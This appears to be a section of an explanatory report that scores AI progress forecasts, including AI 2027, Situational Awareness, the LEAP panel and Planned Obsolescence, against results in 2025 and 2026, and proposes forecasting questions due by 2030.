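*AI 2027* described progress month by month, so its writers could compare the scenario's pace with the actual one. Their review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 in reality.

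| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | By October |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team got 65% by averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The team had good reason to use the lowest figure, since computing power matters less than what AI can do with it.

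The choice of comparison matters even more for time horizons. Progress was 104% as fast as in one of the team's typical model runs for this scenario, but only 66% as fast as on the graph the team published in April 2025, which contained an error. The lower figure is the right one for judging the team by what readers saw.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. It had dropped the old predictions for test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, so part of the revision may reflect the change in method. The team calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The August review also found some clear misses. In the scenario the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but this doesn't seem to have happened, and a survey measure of public concern about AI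 hardly moved.

A pace below 100% is a smaller error than it may appear, because *AI 2027* was one scenario, and even Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was a year later than the scenario's date when the team published it. But the writers graded themselves, and a single percentage can't represent events that went in a different direction from the scenario, such as those in China.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, grades eight of its main predictions. It judges three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. These grades are one person's opinion, and the prediction about AGI matters more than the other seven.

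### Results from 2026

The LEAP panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve at difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median expert expected.

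The error is this large partly because the test was small. A commenter on the Institute's post noted that the section had only 15 problems at the time. Each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points, so GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. The four best models before it had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total.

In LEAP, the median forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. These were also too low, or nearly so, before the Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey. By November, recent models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. If that is their 50% horizon, an 80% horizon ten times shorter would still be about four hours, longer than any of the three medians. This result doesn't show which group was more accurate, because their forecasts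 were almost the same.

Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions in January 2026. In each of five areas, its forecaster named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing during the year and a harder one that she put at about 20%. She scored the predictions in mid-August with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* at the level of a top player after 50 hours: not yet |
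| Organising events | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A film good enough for a festival: not yet |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Ten hours of a very good text adventure: not yet |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

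She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on schedule in organising events. She thinks she would have heard if an AI had planned a whole wedding, because people would pay for that.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, though he says he was also too cautious.

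Todd gives leaders more credit than many critics do, but the finding covers only short-term forecasts. If longer-term forecasts also took up to three times as long as predicted to come true, Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years would become two to nine years. The 18 months of results do not show that the same factor would apply to longer-term forecasts.

Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027 is one of the boldest company forecasts, and it will soon be possible to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, using its own more precise definition. Dario Amodei, the company's head, now says 2027 or 2028, which allows for some delay. Anthropic didn't attach a probability to the original date, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

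### From one year to twenty

The superforecasters' best-documented advantage covers less than a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The AI researchers' date for HLMI, 2042, is nearly 20 times as far away as 300 days. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

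The 2022 tournament offers an indirect test of whose long-term forecasts to trust. The most accurate participants did not mostly agree about the long-term future, so they offered no shared view to adopt. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, meaning the best forecasters were no more worried or relaxed about these risks than the worst.

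This result compares people's short-range accuracy with their opinions about 2100. More accurate short-range forecasters could still prove more accurate about 2100, but nobody can check that yet. The measure of accuracy is also noisy, because it rests on 38 questions and most participants had similar scores. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak relationship could exist. The opinions about 2100 also concerned catastrophes, and somebody could expect HLMI early without expecting a disaster.

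Small errors about the pace of progress become large errors about distant dates. If progress runs at 65% of the speed a forecaster expects, something due in one year arrives about six months late, but something due in 15 years arrives eight years late. Two forecasters could therefore get almost the same score for 2025 and still disagree about HLMI by a decade. This calculation also assumes that both know how much progress is still needed, which is usually what they disagree about.

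Epoch AI illustrates that disagreement with Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland thinks high test scores indicate real progress towards HLMI. Erdil, who argues that HLMI is several decades away, considers them a poor guide. If AI passes every test next year, Lifland will have been right about the tests, but Erdil can say, without contradicting himself, that most of the work towards HLMI remains.

AI can pass tests earlier than expected because people design them to be easy to score. In RE-Bench, for example, an AI gets a well-defined problem and quick feedback, but real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Likewise, an AI could pass every written exam for electricians long before a robot could rewire an old house. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that AI is unusually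 good at such tasks. So when AI reached the milestones early, she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events.

AI revenue counts against this argument, because customers don't pay for test scores. It grew faster in 2025 than even very optimistic forecasters expected, which suggests that AI was quickly becoming useful as well as scoring highly. But revenue from programmers and office workers is evidence about mental work. The 2016 forecasts of robotic tasks are among the few forecasts about manual work that can be scored, and the first to fall due had predicted too early a date.

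The repeated underestimates are therefore some reason to forecast software-only AGI earlier, but a much weaker reason to forecast HLMI earlier. Forecasters have also already reacted to them. AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, so subtracting more years for surprises in that period would count the same evidence twice.

AI forecasters may eventually provide a better test of long-range skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents have probably matched skilled people on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Companies can already give an AI old data and check its predictions against what happened later. In principle, a model trained only on text from before 2005 could forecast 2025, and researchers could score those 20-year forecasts immediately. But AI's skill on ordinary questions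 might not carry over to conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year ago.

### Questions due by 2030

The most useful questions depend on real work and draw very different probabilities from different groups. Few of the questions now open meet both conditions.

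| Due | Question | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Does "powerful AI" exist? | Anthropic expected it; Redwood Research gave about 6% |
| 2027 | Can AI drive a truck better than people? | AI researchers' date in 2016 |
| 2028 | Can AI build a website that processes payments, unaided? | AI researchers gave at least 50% in 2023 |
| 2030 | Has Nick Bostrom affirmed that AGI exists? | AI experts 9%, superforecasters 1% |
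| 2030 | Can robots help in any home or factory, as in the "rapid" scenario? | Economists gave the scenario 14% |

The 2028 date is for one of several milestones that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report from the 2023 survey. Building such a website is purely software work, so success would add little to the evidence from programming tests. The question about Bostrom is a good test of whether AI experts or superforecasters were more accurate only if he says yes.

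The tournament also asked about labour force participation in rich countries in 2030. A large fall would be strong evidence of automation on a scale that few economists expect. Steady participation would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean that AI can't do the jobs or that employers haven't adopted it yet.

A question about robots in unfamiliar homes would be better than any of these for estimating when a machine will be able to do manual work. Forecasters could predict, for example, what share of rewiring jobs a robot will complete without human help at the end of 2029 in 100 houses chosen by an independent tester. Researchers, laboratory staff and superforecasters should all answer it, because most existing results cover only one or two of these groups. Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with each type of forecaster tracked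 separately.

The participants could also say in advance how each result would change their date for HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. If researchers and superforecasters did this for HLMI, each group would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

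The tournament's next questions can be scored in 2030, when the Institute will be able to compare the same people's accuracy after about three years and after about eight. If the forecasters who were most accurate in 2025 do no better than the rest in 2030, their record will be a poor reason to prefer their forecasts for the 2040s. If they are still clearly more accurate, that will be the first direct evidence that skill at forecasting AI lasts for more than a few years.
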